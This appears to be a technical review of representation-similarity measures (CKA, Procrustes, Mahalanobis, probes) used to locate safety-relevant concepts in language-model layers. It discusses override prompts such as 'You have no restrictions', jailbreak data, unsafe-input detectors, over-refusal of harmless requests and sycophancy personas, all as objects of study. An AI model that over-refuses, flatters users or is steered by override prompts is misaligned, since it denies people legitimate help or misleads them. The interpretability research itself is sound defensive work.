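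High-variance directions dominate orthogonal Procrustes distance less than they dominate CKA. Procrustes rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the squared distance that remains, usually after centring both sets and scaling them to the same overall size. In the shared-axes case, it depends on standard deviations, whereas CKA depends on squared variances. Deleting y at layer C produces a Procrustes distance of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 2, against 0.00008 for 1 − CKA. Both are small, but the Procrustes value is about 160 times the other.

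Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested how sensitive CKA is to deleting principal components from BERT's last layer. They deleted the lowest-variance components first and trained a sentiment probe on what remained. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting weights. CKA detected the change only after they had deleted 97% of the components, when the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Procrustes distance detected it after they had deleted about 85%, when accuracy was 70%.

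Data can also have a high CKA score while missing information, even when nobody deliberately truncated it. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started with random noise and adjusted it to resemble recordings from monkeys' brains, using a similarity measure as the target. In one dataset, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of a stimulus. Even when CKA was close to 1, a classifier identified the attended feature less accurately from the synthetic data than from the real recordings. In another test, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but a high CKA was compatible with a wide range of Procrustes scores.

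CKA's emphasis on variance can also make it fall sharply when little of importance has changed. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) cites work by Davari and colleagues showing that moving a subset of the examples can raise or lower CKA without affecting what the network does. For example, if activations have 100 uncorrelated entries of variance 1, a typical example lies about 10 from the average. Moving a random tenth of the examples by 20 in one direction adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 20² = 36 to the variance in that direction, and CKA between the original and altered activations falls from 1 to 0.26. A classifier whose weights are perpendicular to the move would give each example the same score as before.

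CKA can mislead a researcher comparing a model before and after safety training. It may stay near 1 at a layer where a low-variance refusal feature disappeared, and it may drop at a layer where only the representations of a few unusual prompts moved a long way.

### Too few examples push CKA upwards

In thousands of dimensions, unrelated activations are nearly perpendicular, so their dot products are small compared with each activation's dot product with itself. K and L then both have large entries on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so they look alike even if the two sets of activations have nothing in common.

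For two independent random matrices with n rows and with d₁ and d₂ columns, an approximation that Murphy and colleagues quote from earlier work simplifies to:

CKA ≈ 1 / √( (1 + (n + 1)/d₁) (1 + (n + 1)/d₂) )

With 300 examples and 3,584 dimensions on both sides, unrelated data would score about 0.92. Unrelated real activations usually score lower because a few directions hold most of their variance, so they behave as if they had fewer dimensions. But the number of these directions can differ between layers, so the bias can change the shape of a layer profile as well as its height.

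Murphy and colleagues compared image-recognition networks with recordings of human brain activity. As a control, they shuffled the recordings so that each image was paired with the response to a different image. For the magnetic recordings, ordinary CKA gave the same scores for correct and shuffled pairings, and in both cases the scores rose from earlier to later layers. Without the control, that rise could have been mistaken for evidence that later layers resemble the brain more.

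The standard remedy is a debiased CKA, which ignores each example's similarity to itself. Let K̃ and L̃ be the similarity matrices with zeros on the diagonal, kᵢ and lᵢ the sums of their i-th rows, and k and l the sums of all their entries. The debiased version replaces ‖YᵀX‖² with:

H(K, L) = [ Σ K̃ᵢⱼL̃ᵢⱼ + kl / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σ kᵢlᵢ / (n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3))

The last two terms inside the brackets apply the centring. Debiased CKA is H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) H(L, L)). It can be negative, and it averaged zero on Murphy and colleagues' random and shuffled data.

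Some bias remains even so. Each H is correct on average, but the ratio of such estimates generally isn't. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or for squared Procrustes distance. They study an alternative that avoids the division:

CKD² = H(K, K) + H(L, L) − 2H(K, L)

This squared distance has an unbiased estimator. If a researcher samples both examples and neurons, the estimator needs a further correction for neurons paired with themselves. Its variance then shrinks at a rate set by 1/(number of examples) + 1/(number of neurons), and the complexity of the inputs doesn't affect that rate. In a language model, a researcher can record every entry of an activation, so the number of prompts is the main limit on accuracy.

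Xiong and colleagues do not recommend the distance over CKA in general, and they acknowledge that the distance depends on the scale of the activations. Like Euclidean distance, it could therefore rise towards the last layers only because the activation vectors there are longer.

### Benchmarks against behaviour

Several groups have asked which similarity measure best tracks differences in what networks do. Ding and colleagues collected sets of representations that differed in layer, training seed or number of deleted components. Within each set they chose the representation with the best accuracy as a reference. They then checked whether representations further from the reference also differed more from it in accuracy. Their third measure, PWCCA, pairs up directions in the two sets whose scores correlate most strongly and takes a weighted average of those correlations. The rank correlations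 for BERT models were:

| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and training seed | Sentiment probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Deleted components and training seed | Sentiment probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Unfamiliar sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Both training seeds | Questions involving antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
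| Both training seeds | Questions involving numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

CKA did best when the layer varied and worst of the three when low-variance components were removed. All three measures did poorly in the last two rows, so similar activations did not imply similar behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Ding and colleagues favoured Procrustes distance because it was never far behind the best measure.

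*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a larger benchmark, produced a different ranking. It ran 24 measures through six tests on language, vision and graph networks. Two tests check whether similarity tracks differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three check whether a measure can distinguish groups of networks by their training, which used random labels, data with a shortcut that gave the answer away, or artificially altered inputs. The sixth checks whether similarity falls as layers get further apart. Across all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half but did not rank first.

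CKA ranked first in language but did not perform well on every test. For BERT networks trained to classify sentiment, its correlation with differences in accuracy was −0.06. On the shortcut test, CKA scored 0.38 out of 1, while measures that compare each example's nearest neighbours scored 0.64. Preprocessing also affected the scores. Two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first scale the activations to a standard size scored 0.49 and 0.86 at distinguishing BERT networks trained on random labels.

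Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, asked instead which measures best separate families of vision models, but did not test CKA. They compared 35 models from six families, defined by architecture and by whether training used labels. Each measure's score was the average similarity within a family minus the average similarity between families, divided by the standard deviation. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates two models' tables of pairwise dissimilarities between examples, scored highest, at 3.95. A method that matches individual neurons scored 3.59, Procrustes 3.03, and linear regression from one model's activations to the other's 2.02.

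RSA therefore leads in Wu and colleagues' benchmark but does not stand out in ReSi, the benchmark by Klabunde and colleagues. These results are compatible because the benchmarks test different things. In ReSi's vision network example, RSA was worse than CKA at identifying networks trained on random labels (0.75 against 1.00) but better at identifying those trained on altered images (0.98 against 0.90). Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes models of the same family should resemble each other, which need not be true.

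None of these benchmarks tests whether the layer with the lowest or highest similarity is where a network computes a particular concept. ReSi's first five tests use only the last hidden layer. The closest evidence is the first row of Ding and colleagues' table, where CKA tracked how probe accuracy varied across layers. But a measure can track that variation and still misplace the layer of peak accuracy by several layers.

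### Locating the effect of a system prompt

Usama and Chang used an intervention to test the layers that CKA identified. They studied system prompts, the instructions that a developer places before a user's message, in 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations on 100 queries, with and without each of 20 system prompts. They computed CKA over the tokens of each query, averaged it over the queries, and counted a layer as affected if the average fell below 0.95.

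The share of affected layers depended heavily on the type of instruction. In the 14 smaller models it averaged 50.3% for personas, such as a Shakespearean actor, and 44.5% for output formats. Safety instructions affected only 7.3% of layers, about the same as near-empty prompts such as "You are an AI" (4.9%).

To test whether the affected layers mattered, they took the five layers with the lowest CKA and replaced their activations with those from the run without a system prompt, then did the same for the five layers with the highest CKA. They used ten coding queries per model and measured how much each replacement changed the fraction of output lines that looked like code. A model passed if replacing the low-CKA layers changed this fraction by over one percentage point more than replacing the high-CKA layers did. All 17 models passed except SmolLM2-1.7B, which had about one affected layer.

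A difference of slightly more than one percentage point on ten queries was enough to count but could easily be noise, so the count of 16 gives little indication of how large the effects were. In the three largest models they were large, above 0.42 for the low-CKA layers compared with below 0.03 for the others. But some contrast would be likely whatever the layers do, because replacing an activation with a very similar one seldom changes the output much. The test also doesn't validate the 0.95 cut-off. Only about one of the 28 layers in Qwen-2.5-1.5B fell below it, so most of that model's five "affected" layers were above the cut-off. Usama and Chang say the cut-off is about 300 standard deviations below the CKA of identical conditions, but it is only about 16 below according to their reported average of 0.997 and standard deviation of 0.003.

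The patching experiment measured code formatting, so it provides no direct evidence about safety instructions. For safety instructions, Usama and Chang rely on CKA and a probe. The probe identified the type of system prompt with at least 85% accuracy at every layer of the 14 smaller models, even where CKA was close to 1. Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety instructions without restructuring their computation, and that this helps explain why users can override them through prompting.

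CKA is unaffected by shifts, which suggests another explanation. If a safety instruction adds roughly the same vector to the activation of every token in the query, centring removes that vector and CKA stays near 1. Their probe would still detect the instruction, because it uses the difference between the activations with and without the system prompt. Such a shift could change behaviour considerably, as steering does.

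The same problem affects their comparison of restrictive safety instructions with the prompt "You have no restrictions". The layer profiles for the two kinds of instruction had an average correlation of 0.997, which they take as a sign that both use the same pathways. But CKA ignores the direction of a change, so two instructions that pushed the activations in opposite directions could have identical profiles.

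Computing CKA within single queries adds the bias from small samples. For a query of 20 tokens and activations with 4,096 entries, the approximation for random data gives 0.995, well above the 0.95 cut-off. Real activations are less extreme, and persona prompts did fall below the cut-off, so the bias did not hide every change. But it does make a high CKA weaker evidence that nothing changed. Procrustes distance gave nearly the same results as CKA (correlation 0.99), but it also ignores shifts. Cosine similarity between the flattened activations was almost uncorrelated with CKA (0.03).

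### Locating what fine-tuning did to safety

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the most direct use of CKA to locate a safety-relevant change, in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 harmless examples of mathematics, code and other reasoning. Afterwards, the 3-billion-parameter model fulfilled 20.3% of harmful requests, up from 10.0%, and the 7-billion-parameter model fulfilled 25.3%, up from 13.3%. To find the layers responsible, they computed CKA between each model before and after fine-tuning, separately on 300 harmful prompts and 300 harmless ones.

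CKA on the harmful prompts was lowest at the last layer in both models. It was also low there on harmless prompts, so the change was not specific to safety. They therefore divided 1 − CKA on harmful prompts by 1 − CKA on harmless ones:

| | 3-billion model (layers 0–35) | 7-billion model (layers 0–27) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change on harmful prompts | Layer 35 | Layer 27 |
| Ratio at that layer | 1.02 | 0.77 |
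| Highest ratio | 2.27 at layer 23 | 1.50 at layer 17 |
| Layers selected | 20–26 | 15–19 |

Dividing by a baseline moved the apparent location by 12 layers in one model and 10 in the other. The division brings the concept back into the calculation, because the two groups of prompts form a contrast set, but the ratio becomes unstable where both changes are small. In the smaller model, layer 6 had a ratio of 2.21, almost as high as the peak, even though its 1 − CKA on harmful prompts was only 0.024. Zhu and colleagues reasonably treat such early layers as noise, but this means the ratio alone did not determine their choice. With 300 prompts and thousands of dimensions, ordinary CKA would also be biased upwards, and by different amounts for the two groups if harmful prompts vary in fewer directions than harmless ones.

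They then tested the selected layers by fine-tuning the models again with a penalty on movement along a refusal direction at those layers. In the 7-billion-parameter model, harmful compliance fell to 11.3%, below where it had started. In the 3-billion-parameter model, it fell only to 18.7%, because the later layers still moved. Extending the penalty to layers 19–32 lowered harmful compliance in that model to 10.0%. In the larger model, extending the penalty from layers 15–19 to layers 15–23 raised harmful compliance to 19.3%.

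The CKA ratio thus gave a good starting point in one model and too narrow a range in the other. Oddly, in the smaller model, penalising only layers 20 and 21 reduced harmful compliance more than penalising all of layers 20–26 (14.3% against 18.7%), though it also greatly lowered the model's score on a test of safety knowledge. Penalising equally long blocks elsewhere in the network would show how much the CKA ratio contributed to the success in the larger model.

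Zhu and colleagues also use probes to support their choice of layers. In those layers, a probe for whether the original model would refuse did better than always guessing "refuse", though sometimes only slightly. At layer 18 of the smaller model, where they place the start of this signal, the probe's accuracy was 0.923 against a baseline of 0.917, a difference of about two prompts in 300. The accuracy of a probe for whether the request was harmful stayed near 0.98 after fine-tuning, so the models could still distinguish harmful requests that they had begun to fulfil.

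When one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, their axes still correspond, so a researcher can compare activations directly. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) measured how far safety training moved each prompt's last-token activation at each layer, using Euclidean distance on 400 ordinary and jailbreak instructions. Training on examples of refusals moved the activations further than direct preference optimisation did, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. When the refusal training updated only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, activations moved less on ordinary prompts and more on jailbreak prompts.

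This distance includes the uniform shifts that CKA ignores, but like any Euclidean profile it may peak in late layers for reasons unrelated to safety. A large change by either measure also doesn't have to affect refusal. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove that two representations with exactly the same information about the input can support any task equally well. They also prove that two representations can be equally good for one task while differing in details irrelevant to it. Fine-tuning could therefore lower CKA at a layer by changing how the model represents style or format, while leaving everything it needs for refusal intact.

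## Distance measures compared on the same activations

Layers A, B and C were invented to make distance measures disagree about which layer is the peak. Whether the measures also disagree in a real model depends on how its activations vary. The most direct evidence comes from studies that compute several distances on the same activations.

### Depression symptoms at layer 21, 35 or 40

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, applied eight distance measures to the same activations and got four different peak layers. They were looking for where Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model with 62 layers, separates three groups of depression symptoms: mood, bodily symptoms such as poor sleep, and suicidality. Their contrast set was 51 short excerpts from six clinical instruments, with 19 on mood, 24 on bodily symptoms and 8 on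 suicidality. In a pilot run, one instrument had separated from all the others only because it was a bulleted list, so they had Claude Opus 4 rewrite every excerpt as third-person prose. They then recorded every token's activation at the model's input (layer 0) and at the output of each layer, 63 points in all.

Zhu and colleagues computed four distances between excerpts, on the raw token activations and again after rescaling them to length 1. Two of the distances average the token activations in each excerpt and take the Euclidean or cosine distance between the averages. The other two compare the full sets of token activations. Earth mover's distance is the least movement needed to turn one set into the other. Energy distance is twice the average distance between tokens from different excerpts, minus the average distance between tokens within the first excerpt and the average distance between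 tokens within the second.

Each distance produces a 51-by-51 table at every layer. A test called PERMANOVA reduces that table to one number, the pseudo-F:

pseudo-F = [SS_between / (g − 1)] / [SS_within / (n − g)]

Here g is the number of groups (3) and n is the number of excerpts (51). SS_within is the sum of squared distances between excerpts in the same group, divided by the group's size and then added up across groups. SS_between is the same calculation with all 51 excerpts treated as one group, minus SS_within. A pseudo-F near 1 means that excerpts from different groups are no further apart than excerpts from the same group.

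The pseudo-F for two groups of sizes n₀ and n₁ under Euclidean distance equals (n₀n₁/n)‖Δ‖²/tr Σ, which is a constant times the square of Henry's separation score. The "raw" Euclidean profile therefore already divides by the spread at each layer, so it can't rise merely because activations get longer towards the end of the network.

A pseudo-F can also be high because one group is more spread out than the others. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran a second test, PERMDISP, which checks whether the groups are equally spread, and excluded every layer where the difference in spread was significant (P below 0.05). These are the highest values among the remaining layers:

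| Distance | Raw: peak layer | Pseudo-F | P for equal spread | Length 1: peak layer | Pseudo-F | P for equal spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 21 | 6.91 | 0.43 | 35 | 3.66 | 0.11 |
| Earth mover's | 21 | 2.83 | 0.47 | 35 | 2.47 | 0.19 |
| Energy | 21 | 6.49 | 0.65 | 35 | 5.77 | 0.057 |
| Cosine | 36 | 6.35 | 0.069 | 40 | 6.37 | 0.083 |

Zhu and colleagues chose layer 21 for the rest of their work. They argue that three raw distances agree on it, that the groups' spreads are clearly compatible there, and that 6.91 is the highest eligible pseudo-F for any measure.

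The agreement among the three raw distances is weak evidence, because all three depend on the lengths of the same unscaled activations. Five of the eight measures peak between layers 35 and 40, so a simple count would favour the later layers.

The argument from spread is better but still limited. A high P-value does not show that the spreads are equal, especially when one group has only eight excerpts. Zhu and colleagues call all the later peaks narrowly eligible, which fits the peaks with P-values of 0.057 to 0.083 but hardly those with 0.11 or 0.19. The cut-off also affects where the peaks fall. A minimum P-value of 0.10 would have moved three of the five later peaks to other layers.

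Pseudo-F values computed with different distances are not comparable in size. For vectors of equal length, cosine distance is proportional to squared Euclidean distance, and PERMANOVA then squares it again. If the squared Euclidean distance between excerpts is 17% larger across groups than within them, groups of these sizes and equal spread give a pseudo-F of about 3.66. Squaring again turns the 17% into 37% and raises the pseudo-F to about 6.8. The reported values for normalised Euclidean distance and cosine are close to these, so cosine's higher score may come mostly from the extra squaring.

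The choice of layer therefore depends largely on whether length should count. Rescaling before averaging changes how much each token contributes, which is how it could move the cosine peak from layer 36 to layer 40 even though cosine ignores length. For example, if an excerpt has two tokens, at (10, 0) and (0, 1), its raw average is (5, 0.5), which comes almost entirely from the first token, while its average after rescaling is (0.5, 0.5). Gemma rescales each token's activation before passing it to a module, so the normalised distances are arguably closer to what the next module receives. But length still affects the residual stream, because adding the same vector changes the direction of a long activation less than that of a short one.

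Tests on new text could have helped decide between the layers, but Zhu and colleagues ran them only at layer 21. They scored 423 excerpts from a memoir, a handbook and Reddit posts for each of three symptom groups. The matching group had the highest median on each score. Yet the mood excerpts had a median of 0.85 for suicidality and −0.08 for mood, so labelling excerpts by their highest score would mark most of the mood excerpts as suicidal. A separate depression score distinguished the 423 excerpts from descriptions of happy moments with an AUROC of 0.789. These results show that layer 21 carries some usable information, but without the same tests at layers 35 to 40, they don't show that it carries the most.

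### Why four measures agreed on sycophancy

In *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026), four measures of separation all peak at the same layer. Jain and colleagues prompted Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, to respond to 948 situations involving social pressure as three kinds of sycophant: one who agrees out of warmth, one who agrees to win approval, and one who agrees to avoid conflict. A fourth prompt, the baseline, described a balanced, honest person. They recorded the last token's activation and subtracted the baseline activation for the same situation.

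The silhouette score compares each example's distance from its own class with its distance from the nearest other class, on a scale from −1 to 1. The Davies–Bouldin index divides the spread of two classes by the distance between their averages, using the worst pairing for each class. Lower values mean better separation. The Fisher ratio here is the variance between classes divided by the variance within them. The last column gives the range of Mahalanobis distances over the three pairs of classes.

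| Layer | Silhouette | Davies–Bouldin | Fisher ratio | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.138 | 2.40 | 0.42 | 23.8–27.2 |
| 18 | 0.365 | 1.17 | 1.64 | 51.2–68.7 |
| 22 | 0.266 | 1.58 | 1.04 | 26.4–42.1 |
| 26 | 0.162 | 2.56 | 0.58 | 13.4–24.2 |
| 30 | 0.142 | 2.88 | 0.49 | 8.4–18.4 |
| 34 | 0.140 | 2.75 | 0.47 | 6.8–16.7 |

The measures agree partly because Jain and colleagues sampled only six layers, spaced four apart. A measure that peaks anywhere from layer 15 to layer 21 could have its highest sampled value at layer 18, so two measures could peak six layers apart and still seem to agree. They also sampled no layers in the first third of the network, so any peak there would be missed.

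All four measures compare the distance between classes with the spread within them, and none is a plain Euclidean or cosine distance. Their agreement is therefore less surprising than it would be among measures based on different quantities.

Subtracting the baseline probably also helped the measures agree. Before subtraction, most of the variation came from the situations, and the activations for two personas in the same situation had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. That variation is one of the main reasons for the measures to disagree, and subtracting a matched baseline removes much of it, just as deleting the noisy direction did at layer C.

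At layer 18, the subtraction increased the cosine distance between class averages about 36-fold for each of the three pairs, from a range of 0.004 to 0.010 to a range of 0.13 to 0.37. It shortened the averages but left the differences between them unchanged. For small angles, cosine distance is then inversely proportional to the square of the averages' length, so the raw averages must have been about six times as long as the subtracted ones.

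The best-scoring layer varied among other methods in the same study. Jain and colleagues used three clustering algorithms to recover the four conditions without labels, and scored the results from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). K-means scored 1.000 at both layer 18 and layer 22. Spectral clustering, which links each example to its nearest neighbours, scored 0.751 at layer 18 and 1.000 at layer 22. HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions, scored 1.000 at layer 18 and 0.714 at layer 22.

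Even the smallest Mahalanobis distance, 6.8 at layer 34, would correspond to an AUROC above 0.999999 for Gaussian classes, so the peak at layer 18 makes no practical difference to how well the concepts can be read from the activations. The exact distances are also uncertain, because the study's 2,844 subtracted activations, with 3,584 entries each, are too few for an invertible covariance matrix. The distances therefore depend on how one regularises the matrix or reduces its dimensions. The differing persona prompts also make separation easier, although a probe still distinguished the three kinds of sycophancy when only the situation suggested them. Ablation had its largest effects several layers after layer 18.

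### The safety-layers method

The "safety layers" method, introduced in 2024, uses only cosine similarity to find the layers where a safety-trained model begins to treat harmful and harmless requests differently. At each layer, it averages the cosine similarity over random pairs of harmless requests, and separately over random pairs of one harmless and one harmful request. This gives two curves across the layers, and the safety layers are those where the curves separate.

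Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, applied the method to over-refusal, in which a model rejects harmless requests. They used Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 500 pairs of each kind. The harmless requests came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from jailbreak attacks. In all three models, the gap between the curves was almost zero in the earliest layers, grew steeply from the middle layers and then levelled off, so it had an onset but no peak. They concluded that a safety probe's accuracy matters mainly in the layers after that onset.

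A short calculation shows which differences the method can miss. Rescale every activation to length 1, and let m₀ be the average for harmless requests and m₁ the average for harmful ones. Two independent harmless requests have an average cosine of m₀·m₀, and a mixed pair has an average of m₀·m₁. The gap between the curves is therefore:

m₀·m₀ − m₀·m₁ = m₀·(m₀ − m₁)

The gap measures only the part of the difference between the averages that lies along the harmless average. If m₀ is (0.8, 0) and m₁ is (0.8, 0.3), the gap is zero, even if the two classes never overlap. Including harmful–harmful pairs would solve this problem because they supply m₁·m₁, and m₀·m₀ + m₁·m₁ − 2m₀·m₁ is the full squared distance between the averages. Zhang and colleagues measured these pairs in a separate comparison, so they could compute this distance from the similarities they already have.

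Even the full distance would ignore the spread within each class and depend on the token position. Zhang and colleagues used the last token of the input. If every prompt ends with the same template token, activations there start out identical and can differ only after attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The model might encode harm at those earlier tokens several layers before the gap appears at the last one.

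The method also cannot separate harmfulness from other differences between jailbreak prompts and Alpaca instructions, which probably differ in length, style and subject. Zhang and colleagues included a third group of prompts that were harmless but of a kind that models often refuse. These prompts produced activations more similar to those of harmful prompts than ordinary requests did. Cosine similarity may therefore partly reflect alarming wording, or the model's tendency to refuse, rather than harm.

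Zhang and colleagues then retrained the models to refuse fewer harmless requests. In Llama3-8B, over-refusal fell from 40% to 25%, and the success rate of attacks fell from 14% to 9%. But they chose which middle layers to train by following an earlier defence method, so the improvement does not test the layers where the cosine curves separate.

### Profiles with several peaks

A peak layer or an onset summarises a whole profile with one number, which works poorly when a profile has several regions. The profiles of Henry's seven concepts average 2.2 regions each. In OPT-2.7B, a 32-layer model from Meta, the profile for causation has peaks at layers 1, 4 and 23. The number of regions depends on how far a peak must stand out to be counted. In GPT-2-XL, Henry found seven regions across the seven concepts with a threshold of 10% of the profile's maximum, and ten with a threshold of 0.5%.

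Assigning a concept to one layer requires a rule for choosing its main peak, and the rule can change the conclusion. Henry tested whether the seven concepts reach their main peaks in a similar order across 29 base models (models without chat training), applying two rules to the same activations and distance measure. One rule took the tallest peak. The other took the region with the highest composite score, which combines how far the peak rises above the valleys beside it, how much the activations there vary along a single direction, and how many layers the region covers. With the tallest peak, the median rank correlation between a model's order and the average order was 0.43. With the composite score, it was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from no shared order.

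The direction may also differ between peaks. In 34 profiles with both a shallow and a deep peak, Henry compared the mean differences at the two. Their cosine similarity averaged between 0.12 and 0.41, depending on the concept, compared with about 0.02 for random directions and 1 for identical ones. A researcher who picked the other peak would therefore probe or steer along a substantially different direction, as well as at a different layer. It is unclear whether the model represents the concept in two distinct ways or gradually rotates one representation.

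These figures come from the second version of the paper, published in August 2026, which corrects the first version from May. The first version reported 3.4 regions per profile and found that concepts peaked in a broadly consistent order in all 26 models. When Henry rebuilt the data with 250 pairs of texts per concept, the number of regions per profile fell to 2.2, and the main peak for credibility in GPT-2-XL moved from layer 29 to layer 45 of 48. Henry could not reproduce the consistent order. The second version confirms none of the seven predictions Henry had published in advance, although a larger follow-up with 17 concepts rates three of them as partially supported.

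The choice of texts can change where a concept peaks even when the method stays fixed. For four models, Henry compared peaks from text pairs written by one language model with peaks from pairs written by fourteen. The median change in peak depth was 9.4 percentage points, or about three layers in a 32-layer model. If two papers use different measures and different texts and report peaks three layers apart, the texts alone could explain the gap. The depression study applied all eight measures to the same recordings, so differences in data can't explain its shift from layer 21 to layer 35, which covers 23% of the model's depth.

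### Do concepts lie in low-variance directions?

Dividing a distance by total spread gives a different result from using the full covariance matrix mainly when a concept lies in directions of unusually high or low variance. The broadest evidence comes from Acharya and colleagues, who compared 27 word-level concepts, such as verb tense and male–female, with the principal axes of the vocabulary's covariance. Their summary score is zero if each axis's share of the concept vector matches its share of the variance, and negative if the vector is weighted towards low-variance axes. The average score was negative in all 17 models, with a mean of −0.28.

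However, most of that figure has little to do with concepts. A few axes hold much of the variance, so even random directions lie mostly along the other axes, and they scored between −0.16 and −0.28. Concepts leaned further towards low variance than matched random directions in 13 of the 17 models, by an average of 0.08. The exceptions were two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE. Acharya and colleagues also found scores between −0.17 and −0.28 for probe weights and for features from sparse autoencoders, but these are within the range for random directions. The evidence that concepts lean towards low variance more than random directions do is therefore considerably weaker than the count of 17 out of 17 suggests.

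The score also varies with depth. It was −0.01 for the model's input vectors, −0.17 after the first layer, about −0.30 near the middle and −0.28 at the end. If activations vary most in the same directions as the vocabulary, measures based on total spread would understate separability most in the middle layers, where researchers often look for safety-relevant concepts. Acharya and colleagues did not test whether activations vary this way, and they leave open whether their result holds for abstract concepts such as honesty.

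In the sycophancy study, Jain and colleagues computed the principal axes of the baseline-subtracted activations at layer 18 for each of three kinds of sycophancy. The leading axes, which held about 40% of the variance, were almost the same for all three. The kinds differed along axes with less variance. A measure dominated by the leading axes would detect sycophancy in general but could fail to distinguish the three kinds.

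The same issue affects the plots that often accompany distance measurements. Zhang and colleagues plotted Llama3-8B's final-layer activations on their first two principal axes to show that over-refused requests overlap with harmful ones. These axes account for 47% of the variance. Two groups can overlap completely in such a plot and still be easy to separate along one of the remaining axes.

### Mahalanobis distance without unsafe examples

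Accounting for covariance does not guarantee a good measure. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur et al., 2026) tested Mahalanobis distance as a detector that learns only from safe inputs. The detector estimates the average μ and covariance Σ of the safe inputs' activations, then scores each new activation h as √((h − μ)·Σ⁻¹(h − μ)). A high score marks the input as unusual and therefore possibly unsafe.

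A detector fitted only to safe inputs has no information about which direction leads from safe to unsafe, whereas a measure of distance between two known classes can use that direction. The detector adds up deviations in all directions, and most of them are noise. Suppose activations are Gaussian with 4,096 entries, and unsafe inputs lie five standard deviations from safe ones along a single direction. The squared score for a safe input averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. An unsafe input adds only 25 to that average, which gives an AUROC of about 0.58. The best linear probe, trained on both classes, would reach 0.9998 on the same data.

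Chen and colleagues compared this detector with one that uses no covariance. The alternative turns activations into sparse autoencoder features, groups the safe examples into clusters, and measures the distance to the nearest cluster centre using only the most frequently active features. These are the AUROCs:

| Model | Mahalanobis distance | Distance to nearest cluster | Supervised linear probe |
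|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.892 | 0.914 | 0.993 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.913 | 0.937 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.914 | 0.915 | 0.993 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.843 | 0.900 | 0.990 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901 | 0.856 | 0.983 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.756 | 0.762 | 0.982 |

Mahalanobis distance did far better than in the single-direction example, so unsafe inputs must differ from safe ones in many directions or by large amounts. It still missed information in the activations. In the smallest model it reached only 0.756, while a probe trained on labelled examples reached 0.982. A low Mahalanobis score is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't distinguish safe from unsafe inputs.

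The better distance also depended on the model. The cluster distance led by 0.057 in GPT-oss, and Mahalanobis distance led by 0.045 in Gemma 4. The two methods differ in their features and clustering as well as in their use of covariance, so the results don't isolate the effect of covariance.

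## Probe accuracy compared with distance, and what a probe can pick up

The distances in the last section treat noisy directions in fixed ways, whereas a trained probe can learn to discount them. The probe's accuracy may therefore peak at a different layer from any of those distances. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) measured probe accuracy and separation along the mean difference, using the same activations from four small open models.

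### Self-harm at layer 14 or layer 27

The contrast sets came from two collections of social media posts. X-Sensitive supplied 200 posts about self-harm and 200 others, and SH-Detection supplied 300 of each. At every layer, the researchers recorded the activation at each post's last token and trained a logistic regression probe with five-fold cross-validation. They also scored every post along the mean difference and summarised those scores with Cohen's d:

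d = (s̄₁ − s̄₀) / √((σ₁² + σ₀²)/2)

Here s̄₁ and s̄₀ are the average scores of the two classes, and σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances of the scores within each class. Like Mahalanobis distance, d measures the gap between the class means in standard deviations, but only along the direction of the mean difference. If the classes have equal covariances, d therefore can't exceed Mahalanobis distance.

The table shows both results at each probe's best layer. The fifth column gives the AUROC converted to a distance with Sadeghi and Becker's formula, so that it is on the same scale as d.

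| Dataset | Model | Best probe layer | Probe AUROC | AUROC as a distance | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Sensitive | Qwen3-0.6B | 28 of 28 | 0.703 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| X-Sensitive | Llama 3.2-1B | 16 of 16 | 0.808 | 1.23 | 1.26 |
| X-Sensitive | Llama 3.2-3B | 28 of 28 | 0.804 | 1.21 | 1.14 |
| X-Sensitive | Gemma-3-4B | 34 of 34 | 0.817 | 1.28 | 0.71 |
| SH-Detection | Qwen3-0.6B | 27 of 28 | 0.923 | 2.02 | 2.03 |
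| SH-Detection | Llama 3.2-1B | 16 of 16 | 0.952 | 2.35 | 2.06 |
| SH-Detection | Llama 3.2-3B | 27 of 28 | 0.972 | 2.70 | 2.08 |
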